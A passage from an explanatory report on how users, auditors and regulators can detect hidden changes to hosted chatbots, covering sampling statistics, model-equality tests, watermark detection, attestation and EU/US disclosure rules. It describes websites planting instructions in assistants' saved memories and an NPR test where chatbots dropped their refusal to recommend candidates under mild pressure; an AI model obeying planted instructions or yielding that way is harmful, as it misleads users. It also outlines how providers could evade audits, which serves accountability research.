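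The count shows that real companies tried this, but not how often it worked. An assistant may ignore the instruction, and a user who opens the list of saved memories may be able to find and delete it. The provider profits from sponsored responses, but it has every reason to block these instructions. Microsoft treats the buttons as an attack on the assistant. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers would not cover the buttons, because they are not paid ads.

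## Can a user or an outside auditor detect hidden changes?

Someone who opens an assistant's list of saved memories may find an instruction that a website planted. Most changes a provider makes leave no such entry, so outsiders have to infer them from the chatbot's description of itself, copies of its instructions, or its answers. These sources differ greatly in how much they can prove.

### Asking the chatbot and reading its instructions

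The easiest test is to ask the chatbot which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put such questions 500 times each to four open-weight models and to compressed copies of them. The models' answers identified only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Answers about size or compression were correct less than 5% of the time and often contained made-up figures. Answers about identity also became much less reliable when the system prompt included the sentence "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI."

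A model can't inspect the servers it runs on. It has only its input text and what it learned in training, so it can correctly report a switch of model only if the provider's software supplies that fact. The technical data that ChatGPT sent to browsers in September 2025 was therefore better evidence of rerouting than anything the chatbot wrote about itself.

A published or leaked system prompt is stronger evidence because it can show that a company wrote a particular instruction. Version histories like xAI's also show when the wording changed. But a leaked copy may be incomplete or partly invented, so Lin and colleagues looked for a second copy of each prompt in their audit. Even a genuine prompt doesn't show how closely the model follows it, or reveal changes made elsewhere, such as a lower threshold in a safety classifier or the steering vectors that Anthropic considered for Fable 5.

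### How many answers it takes

Finding changes of that kind requires comparing answers. A user might ask the same question from two accounts, or repeat old questions because the chatbot seems to have got worse. In both cases the answers can differ by chance, and it takes a surprisingly large number of them to rule that out.

Suppose a chatbot used to answer 90% of a user's questions correctly and now answers 87%. The user wants a test that wrongly reports a change only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and that detects this fall 80% of the time. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates, the number of questions needed before and after the change is

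*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here *n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.03², or about 1,770 questions in each group. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small changes are far harder to detect than large ones:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions needed in each group |
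|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | about 60 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 87% | about 1,770 |
| 90% | 89% | about 14,700 |

A person who asks 20 questions is therefore unlikely to learn much about a three-point fall in accuracy. The chatbot would get four or more of the 20 wrong about 13% of the time at the old accuracy and 26% at the new one. Many complaints at once are not necessarily better evidence. If 1,000 people each ran a proper test on an unchanged chatbot, about 25 would conclude that it had got worse and 25 that it had improved, and those who thought it had got worse are probably more likely to post about it.

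Asking the chatbot the same questions both times reduces the number needed, because hard questions then affect both versions equally. If 4% of the questions went from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 430 questions would be enough to detect the three-point fall. Asking them by hand would still take a day, and the questions must have known answers and have been saved before anyone suspected a change.

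### The app and the API

Auditors usually send their questions automatically through the API, so they may be testing a different product from the one people use. Wang and colleagues compared the API with real accounts and found that the two can give very different answers. A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how this difference can undermine an audit.

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, and Gardner (2026) summarise a study of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit's researchers used the exact wording of popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated,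 and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers had such faults, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reported on errors in chatbots' answers to voters. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit behind the research replied that it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

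Anthropic's objection is plausible, because the company had recently changed the default instructions in its app to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice. But asking whom to vote for is different from asking about a registration deadline, and Anthropic did not show that the missing safeguards would have corrected the deadlines. The nonprofit's comparison largely resolves the objection if it was sound, but readers would need to know how many answers it covered to judge that. Anthropic could not have raised the objection if the researchers had used the app throughout.

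Automated audits that send only one message per conversation can also miss answers that a chatbot gives after follow-up messages. In a small test by NPR, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. Most made recommendations once the reporters wrote that the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three messages every chatbot except Gemini had supplied a list.

Testing a real app takes more work. Auditors need accounts with different ages, plans and memory settings, and they have to record the date and location because the provider can vary the product by both. They also can't see which part of the app caused a difference, so they learn the most by sending the same questions through the app and the API on the same day. Even then, they don't know how often ordinary users ask the questions they test. Anthropic could count such questions in its own logs. Its *Preparing for the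 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

Accuracy tests can miss a change that affects wording more than correctness. A two-sample test looks for any difference between two sets of answers and doesn't need a correct answer to compare them with. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for auditing companies that run other developers' open-weight models and sell access to them. Because the original weights are public, an auditor can run the genuine model and compare its answers with the seller's.

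The researchers gave both models 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a short piece of Wikipedia text, and collected about ten continuations per prompt. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions, out of 50, at which both had the same token. They then calculated

distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the seller's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

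In the painkiller example, where each answer is one word, two answers from the untouched model match with probability 0.46. If the seller has secretly lowered the temperature to 0.5, two of the seller's answers match with probability 0.65, and one of the seller's answers matches one from the untouched model with probability 0.53. The distance is then 0.46 + 0.65 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.05. If the seller had changed nothing, it would be 0.46 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.

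In a real sample the distance is never exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large it can be by chance. One method is to mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the distance between the groups, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the distances from the random splits, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

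In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. It almost always detected a swap between unrelated models, and it detected about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's version of one model, covering nine companies and four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two would be expected to differ by chance.

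This is good evidence that buyers often did not get exactly the model they expected, but it doesn't show that 11 endpoints gave worse answers or that anybody cheated. A seller may have compressed the model, added a watermark, trained it further or made a mistake in the sampling software. Some endpoints differed more from the reference than an entirely different model would have. The test can also detect the effects of training on an unrelated subject. After the researchers briefly trained a model on computer code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia text.

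The larger difficulty with ChatGPT and Claude is that their weights aren't public, so an auditor can't use them as a reference. An auditor can save answers from an earlier date and test whether the service has changed since, but can't test whether it originally matched the provider's description. In a consumer app, the test might also report a change every day, because the date in the system prompt changes, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this alone can alter a model's answers.

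### Providers that try to pass the test

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest company could avoid detection. One way is to compress its model by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the model needs and usually changes its answers very little. The researchers trained classifiers to tell a compressed model's text from the original's, but these were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier distinguishes unrelated models with about 98% accuracy.

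In their experiments, the two-sample test also did badly on smaller models compressed to 8 bits. It detected the change less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is the false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues had found that it detected 8-bit compression well with the same number of prompts and the same answer length. The test's power therefore seems to depend on details such as the model and the compression software, so a pass is weak evidence that a seller has changed nothing.

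A company can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the switch harder to detect. If it diverts a share *s* of requests, the distance in the two-sample test shrinks to *s*² times its full value, so diverting one request in five leaves 4% of the distance. In the painkiller example, the distance would fall from 0.05 to 0.002. Accuracy tests also become less sensitive. If the cheaper model is 15 points less accurate, diverting a fifth of requests lowers average accuracy by three points, and detecting that drop takes 1,770 questions per group.

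A company can recognise well-known test questions and give them to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions that look like ordinary use and spreading them over several accounts.

If an API returns the model's probabilities with its text, an auditor can run a much stronger test by comparing the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many samples. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic's returned none. Several providers had already restricted what their APIs disclosed, after researchers used such features to reconstruct a model's full set of token scores.

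Researchers have since applied these methods to companies that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three resellers and found that the models one of them sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 answered mathematics and science questions statistically differently from the official models. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a seller is running the right model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models and estimates what share of requests a reseller has diverted. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit, without a reference model, how much reasoning effort a customer receives. This matters because customers can pay for reasoning that they never see.

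A reseller audit compares the reseller's service with the official one as the standard. It can expose a reseller who sells a cheap model as GPT-5, but it can't show whether OpenAI itself changed GPT-5 last week.

### Looking for a watermark without the key

A hidden watermark is easier to look for than most changes because it follows a repeating pattern. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests for three popular families of watermark. The tests require a limited number of requests, but not the key or the model's probabilities. They worked on a range of watermarks and open-weight models, and the paper shows that they can also be run on commercial APIs. It concludes that watermarks, including kinds that preserve the model's average probabilities, are easier to detect than people had believed.

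A user or auditor can detect a watermark because it repeats the same bias whenever the same words come before. Under the Gumbel method, ten requests that end in "The usual choice is" would all get the same drug name. An unmarked model would give the same name all ten times only about 0.6% of the time.

A temperature of zero would also produce ten identical answers, so the auditor has to rule that out by changing the preceding words without changing their meaning. At temperature zero, a model without a watermark should usually keep naming paracetamol. With the watermark, the drug named would vary with the wording, and over many wordings each drug would appear about as often as the model's probabilities predict.

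The auditor needs precise control over the text that precedes each answer, which a consumer app with its own system prompt and memories doesn't provide. Newer schemes such as textGrain and Mistral's may be harder to detect, because they weaken the repetition that makes the Gumbel method detectable. A negative result can therefore mean that there is no watermark, that the tests don't cover the type of watermark used, or that the auditor collected too few answers. A positive result shows a keyed pattern in the text but not what the provider uses it for.

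### Proof of what ran

All these tests infer the cause of an answer from the answer itself. A provider could instead prove directly which model it ran. One way is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and model file it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one that the provider or an auditor has published. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprints no longer match.

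A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The proof shows that a particular model produced a given answer from a given input, and the user can check it without seeing the model's parameters. Cai and colleagues consider this method still too slow for large models. They find trusted hardware more promising because it needs less computing power, but it works only if providers install and use it.

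Such a proof would show whether the same model answered on Monday and on Friday, which no amount of questioning can fully establish. But it covers only what goes into the fingerprint. If the fingerprint includes the model file but not the system prompt, the router or the memory software, the provider can change those three and the proof will still be valid. The fingerprint of a secret model also does not show how the model behaves. An auditor would have to examine the model and the rest of the system once, and the fingerprint would then show whether users were still getting what the auditor examined.

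### Why the cause is hard to find

Users who correctly notice that a chatbot has become worse may still be wrong about the reason. In August and early September 2025 many people complained about Claude's answers, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving money. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) blames three faults in the systems that run the model:

- Anthropic's software sent some requests to the wrong servers. This began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change in how the company distributed its load, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
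- A faulty configuration put odd characters or broken code into some answers.
- Another fault led the system to pick lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

The last two faults began in late August, within about a day of each other. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults produced different symptoms at different rates depending on which hardware handled a request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked at first like normal variation. One person could get broken code while a colleague with the same subscription saw nothing wrong, and their reports didn't point to a single cause.

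By the sample-size formula, an outside auditor had a poor chance of detecting the misrouting. Suppose, as an invented example, that misrouted requests got answers that were 20 percentage points less accurate. When those requests made up 0.8% of the total, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points, and the auditor would have needed about 556,000 questions in each group to detect the drop. When they made up 16%, about 1,570 questions in each group would have been enough, but the auditor would have had to ask them all in that hour.

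Even with access to the logs, the code and the model, Anthropic took weeks to find the causes of a drop in Claude's quality. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it announced on 12 September that it had found them, more than five weeks after the first fault began. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

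In the postmortem, Anthropic also denies that it ever lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". The detailed account makes this denial more credible, since employees or cloud partners could easily expose an invented story with dates and technical causes. But outsiders can't inspect the servers, and finding three faults doesn't rule out a fourth cause. Users complained about Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, again in spring 2026. The company again named "specific technical causes" and said it had fixed them, according to Fortune (2026).

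Several other causes could produce the same complaints. A provider may start using a compressed model, shorten the hidden reasoning or edit the system prompt. Under heavy load, it may send requests to a smaller model. Load can also change answers unintentionally, because servers process many users' requests together and the size of the group can slightly alter the rounding in the calculations. This occasionally changes which token the model picks. Users also start asking harder questions as they get used to a chatbot, and some get several bad answers in a row by chance.

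An auditor can separate some of these causes by asking a fixed set of questions every hour for several weeks. If accuracy fell at busy times, that would count against a denial like Anthropic's. A sudden fall at a particular hour suggests that the company released something new. But an edit to the prompt, a new compression method and a bug can all arrive in the same software release, and their effects may look identical from outside.

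### Running a model at home

A person who downloads and runs an open-weight model can avoid much of this checking, because no provider can change the system prompt, reroute their requests or add a watermark during sampling. They can compare fingerprints of the model file over time to confirm that it hasn't changed. They can also change one line of the system prompt and compare the answers, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do when the provider controls and hides that prompt.

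The effects of training, such as DeepSeek-R1's insecure code and Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking skills, stay in the weights. The owner can test for them but may never think to ask the question that would reveal them. Local software can also introduce hidden changes, for instance through a default system prompt or temperature setting that the owner never checks.

The main drawback of running an open-weight model yourself is lower capability. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest hosted ones, and most people can't run the best open-weight models at home. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used for each. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. A model with 9 billion parameters needs only about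 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on an ordinary laptop, but it is much less capable. The owner also has to accept the kind of compression that a hosted provider might use secretly, although the owner knows it has been applied.

A small local model may be good enough for rewriting a private letter. But it could easily answer a question about a voting deadline worse than the chatbots in the election study did, because it has no information about events after its training unless the owner connects it to a search engine.

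People who want a larger open-weight model can rent access from a company that runs it, and Gao and colleagues note that most users of Llama 3.1 405B have to. Renting means trusting a host again, and 11 of the 31 endpoints in that study did not match the published model. But because the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can produce reference answers and check the host for less than a dollar. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT or Claude, because their weights are not public.

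## What must providers disclose?

When a chatbot's weights are secret, a legal duty to disclose could reveal what outside tests can't. Several laws and codes already impose such duties, but many require providers to send the information to an authority or put it in a form that only software can read. Providers have to disclose much less to the people who use the chatbot.

### System prompts

The European Union's clearest rule on system prompts is in a code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The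 last item on the measure's list is "providing the system prompt", as quoted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Signing is voluntary, and a developer may show in another way that it complies with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

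One model can run behind a chat app, a coding tool and a search product, each with its own system prompt, and the EU code of practice does not make clear which of these prompts the developer must supply. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that disclosure is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's precautions against systemic risk are appropriate. On that reading, the developer's report should include the prompts of all its own systems that use the model. GovAI also suggests comparing these prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, to catch a company that hands over text it doesn't use.

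Even this generous reading leaves out a pharmacy chain's prompt for its help desk, because the chain did not develop the model. It also ties disclosure to large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. An instruction like WhatsApp's, which kept a regulator's name from users, would hardly affect an assessment of those dangers.

The public sees little of this. The code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that two of the eight developers it examined published the system prompts of their leading products. Both had started doing so before the rules took effect that August.

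In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a condition for selling to the federal government. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to put this into contracts in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. They must ask every vendor for four things:

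- the policy on acceptable use
- the model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

System prompts are on a second list, of items an agency may request if it thinks it needs them. That list also includes the kinds of output that safety filters block, changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and any prompts or filters that a reseller has added. A vendor could therefore win a contract without disclosing its system prompt.

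Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is one such update. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get "a free pass". The second objection is slightly overstated, because agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending those contracts.

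One clause of the executive order bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The order lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents. A company with a politically slanted prompt thus has a legal reason to disclose it, but only for models it sells to the government.

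Courts can punish developers for what a prompt contains even where no rule requires anyone to disclose it, but only after someone has found the prompt. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai case in which two developers of a companion app went to prison for writing prompts that bypassed the model's ethical limits to produce banned content for profit.

### Watermarks and labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market (confirmed by Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker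 (2026).

The Act makes exceptions for tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's input substantially unchanged. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 add detail on such exceptions, for example for short outputs, source code and translations. Anthropic goes further by watermarking Claude's translations.

The guidelines are not binding, though national authorities will probably follow them. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

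A separate voluntary code contains the technical rules. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. This threshold is low, since text watermarking works best on long passages. Images and other files generally need two kinds of mark, such as a watermark and signed metadata, but plain text needs only one because it can't carry metadata.

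Companies that sign the code can rely on its measures as evidence that they comply with the Act, whereas other companies have to prove that their own methods are adequate, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the part for providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not xAI.

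Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle for free. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, so that someone checking a document doesn't have to try each company's tool. But PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, reports that the code restricts text-watermark detection to specialists because it is less reliable. The restriction protects students and others from false accusations by people who misread a score. It also leaves most readers with no way to find the marks that the law requires in text.

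Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty requires telling users that a watermark has influenced the choice of words.

China requires a visible label on AI-generated content. Its rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio and video. For text, a provider can put the label in the text itself or display a notice beside it in the app. Generated files must also carry a label in their metadata. The rules encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at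 least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text, so the provider of a text-only chatbot has nothing to mark. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date from January to 2 August 2026.

### Profiles and inferences

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives users rights directly. It has applied since 2018, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not change it. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

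The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health, interests, behaviour or similar traits. A provider must explain in its privacy notice what data it uses, why and for how long. A user can also have errors corrected and demand a copy of the data, which the provider must normally supply within a month.

These rights largely extend to a provider's guesses about a user. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data, because an opinion about a person is information about that person. In 2022 it ruled that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation gets the stricter protection for sensitive data. By the same reasoning, a stored note that a user is "probably Catholic" belongs in the reply to an access request, and the provider needs a special justification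 for keeping it, such as explicit consent.

But an access request can produce only data the provider has stored. If the model guesses the user's religion anew in each conversation and the provider doesn't store the guess, there is no record to disclose. The right to transfer one's data to another company is even narrower, because it covers data the user provided but not what the company inferred from it.

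The duty to explain an automated decision is also limited, mainly to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. It probably wouldn't cover a student who gets a simpler physics explanation because the chatbot profiled them as low-income. The provider has to describe its profiling in general, but it doesn't have to attach a note to that explanation.

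If a user exercises the right to object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop. It can continue other profiling based on its "legitimate interests" if it shows compelling reasons. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, though California's privacy law lets residents request the inferences a company has drawn to build a profile of them.

### Paid content

Advertising law gives users a notice as they read the content, which the other rules mostly don't. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids companies from hiding the commercial purpose of what they present. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes paid promotion disguised as editorial content. Since 2022 the list has also included search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payment for a higher ranking.

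In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. Under its 2015 policy on advertisements that resemble other content, an ad can be deceptive because people don't recognise it as an ad, even if every statement in it is true. This matters because the chatbot that persuaded readers to choose sponsored books rarely made anything up.

A card below an answer, marked as sponsored and showing the advertiser's name, meets the basic duty in both places. If the tent shop instead paid for its place in the parent's packing list, the provider would have to disclose the payment with the recommendation, and a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. It is less certain whether a written answer counts as "search results" under the EU's list, but the general ban on hiding a commercial purpose should apply either way.

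The experiments with labelled sponsored answers suggest that a label can satisfy the law and still have little effect on users. Regulators can require a more prominent label, but they would find it hard to limit how persuasive an answer is.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to reveal who paid for an ad and the main reasons it reached a particular person, and it bans them from targeting ads by profiling people's sensitive data. The largest platforms and search engines must also keep a public archive of their ads. ChatGPT users would learn a good deal from these disclosures about how past chats affect advertising, but the duties apply only if a chatbot legally counts as a platform or search engine. The 2026 amendments anticipate that some AI systems will qualify.

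None of these rules clearly covers a model whose training has made it more likely to encourage shopping in general. No advertiser has paid for any particular sentence, so there is nothing obvious to label.

### Refusals, rerouting and weaker answers

Neither the AI Act nor general consumer law requires a provider to tell users each time it refuses a request, switches models or weakens an answer. The provider must tell users that the chatbot is an AI, but it doesn't have to say which model wrote the reply.

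The closest protection in the EU is a 2019 directive on digital content and services. It covers consumers who pay money and, in many cases, those who provide personal data instead. The service must match the contract and offer the quality that people can reasonably expect. If a fault becomes apparent during a continuing subscription, the company must prove that the service met this standard. This helps users, who would struggle to prove a small fall in accuracy themselves.

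The directive also requires companies to tell consumers reasonably in advance about changes that make a service worse in more than a minor way. Consumers can then usually cancel without charge within 30 days. Permanently replacing the model in a paid plan with a much weaker one could require this notice. Rerouting a single message probably wouldn't, because the effect is small and the contract can describe routing as part of the service.

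Subscribers who picked one model from ChatGPT's menu in September 2025 and got another might have had a better argument under the rules on misleading practices. Both the EU and the United States prohibit companies from misleading buyers about what they are paying for. The outcome would depend on what OpenAI had told subscribers before they signed up, and a general warning that it may switch models could be enough to defeat their claim.

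Consumer law also doesn't cover many of the people that Fable 5's hidden safeguard was designed to affect, because developers of AI models usually buy access for their work. They have to rely on their contract, which the provider writes.

Companies can be liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Lin and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that ruled against a company whose chatbot had invented a refund policy, because the company "did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate". That customer could show the tribunal a false statement, but someone who receives a vague answer has no such evidence and may not know that a fuller answer existed.

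The GDPR could provide a partial remedy. If a provider stores a safety score or routing decision with a user's account, that record is arguably personal data that the user can request. But the reply may arrive a month after the painkiller question, and the provider can withhold details that would expose trade secrets or help people evade its safeguards.

Officials can learn about these practices in general terms. Under Measure 7.1, the AI Office receives a list of topics the model should refuse, and a US agency can ask what a vendor's filters block. Neither disclosure would show that a particular user's harmless question had triggered a filter.

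The Digital Services Act offers a legal model for a stronger rule. It requires hosting services to give a person a reason when they remove that person's post. An equivalent for chatbots could require much less, perhaps the name of the model that answered and a notice when a safeguard has limited the reply. Providers wouldn't need to reveal what triggered the safeguard.

### Confidential audits or full publication

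*AISPA*, by Lin and colleagues, proposes confidential audits in which independent auditors would check each prompt before release for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. A prompt that met the standard could receive a public certificate, while one that failed would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix it.

The certificate would be only as good as the pass mark, which they do not set. If a single problematic instruction meant failure, 34 of the 88 products they examined would have failed, and a coding assistant told to proceed without confirmation would be treated like a chatbot told to deny that it is an AI. If auditors weighed good instructions against bad ones, a long prompt could hide a serious fault. In their analysis, Lin and colleagues calculate

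balance = (protective − problematic) / (protective + problematic) × 100%.

A prompt with 60 protective instructions and one that conceals a sponsor would score 97%. The score isn't proposed as a pass mark, but the example shows why an auditor should treat some instructions as disqualifying.

Auditors using the framework also skip any instruction that only makes the product work, and a travel company could argue that promoting its partners' flights is one of these. Auditors would need the power to reject that argument, and enough independence to do so even if the company is paying them. Lin and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors need oversight too, because the field lacks clear, enforceable standards.

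Auditors could keep a certificate up to date by reviewing every edit, but several rounds of human review would be slow for a company that changes its instructions as often as xAI did in July 2025. A signed fingerprint of the approved text could at least show users whether that text was still in use.

The alternative is to require companies to publish their prompts in full. Anyone could then look for bad instructions, including people whose interests an auditor wouldn't think of, such as a novelist or someone locked out of an account. Critics found Fable 5's hidden safeguard this way. If companies also had to keep a dated history, publication would expose changes as they happened.

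Besides helping attackers and rivals, compulsory publication could push companies to move instructions out of the main prompt, for example into help articles like WhatsApp's, or to train a preference into the weights, where nobody can read it as text. Companies could avoid audits of prompts in the same ways. A rule requiring either publication or audits would therefore have to cover every instruction the software adds, and would still need to be combined with tests of the chatbot's behaviour.

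The case for secrecy depends on what an instruction does, so a law could combine the two proposals. It could require companies to publish any instruction that favours a sponsor or limits what users may learn about their rights, and to submit safeguards that attackers could exploit for confidential review. Auditors, rather than the companies, would decide doubtful cases.

As of December 2026, the main rules leave these gaps:

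| Practice | Main rule | Who receives the information | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | EU code for general-purpose AI; US federal purchasing memo | AI Office; US agencies that ask | No general duty to show users; most deployers' prompts left out |
| Text watermarks | EU AI Act, Article 50; China requires visible labels instead | In the EU, approved specialists with a detector; in China, readers | Most EU readers can't check; California leaves out text |
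| Profiling | GDPR | The user, in a privacy notice or on request | Guesses that nobody stores; no notice with the affected answer |
| Advertising | EU consumer law; US ban on deceptive practices | The user, with the ad | Training that favours shopping in general |
| Refusals, rerouting and weaker answers | Consumer and contract law | The user, through general terms or notice of a lasting change | No duty to announce a single event |
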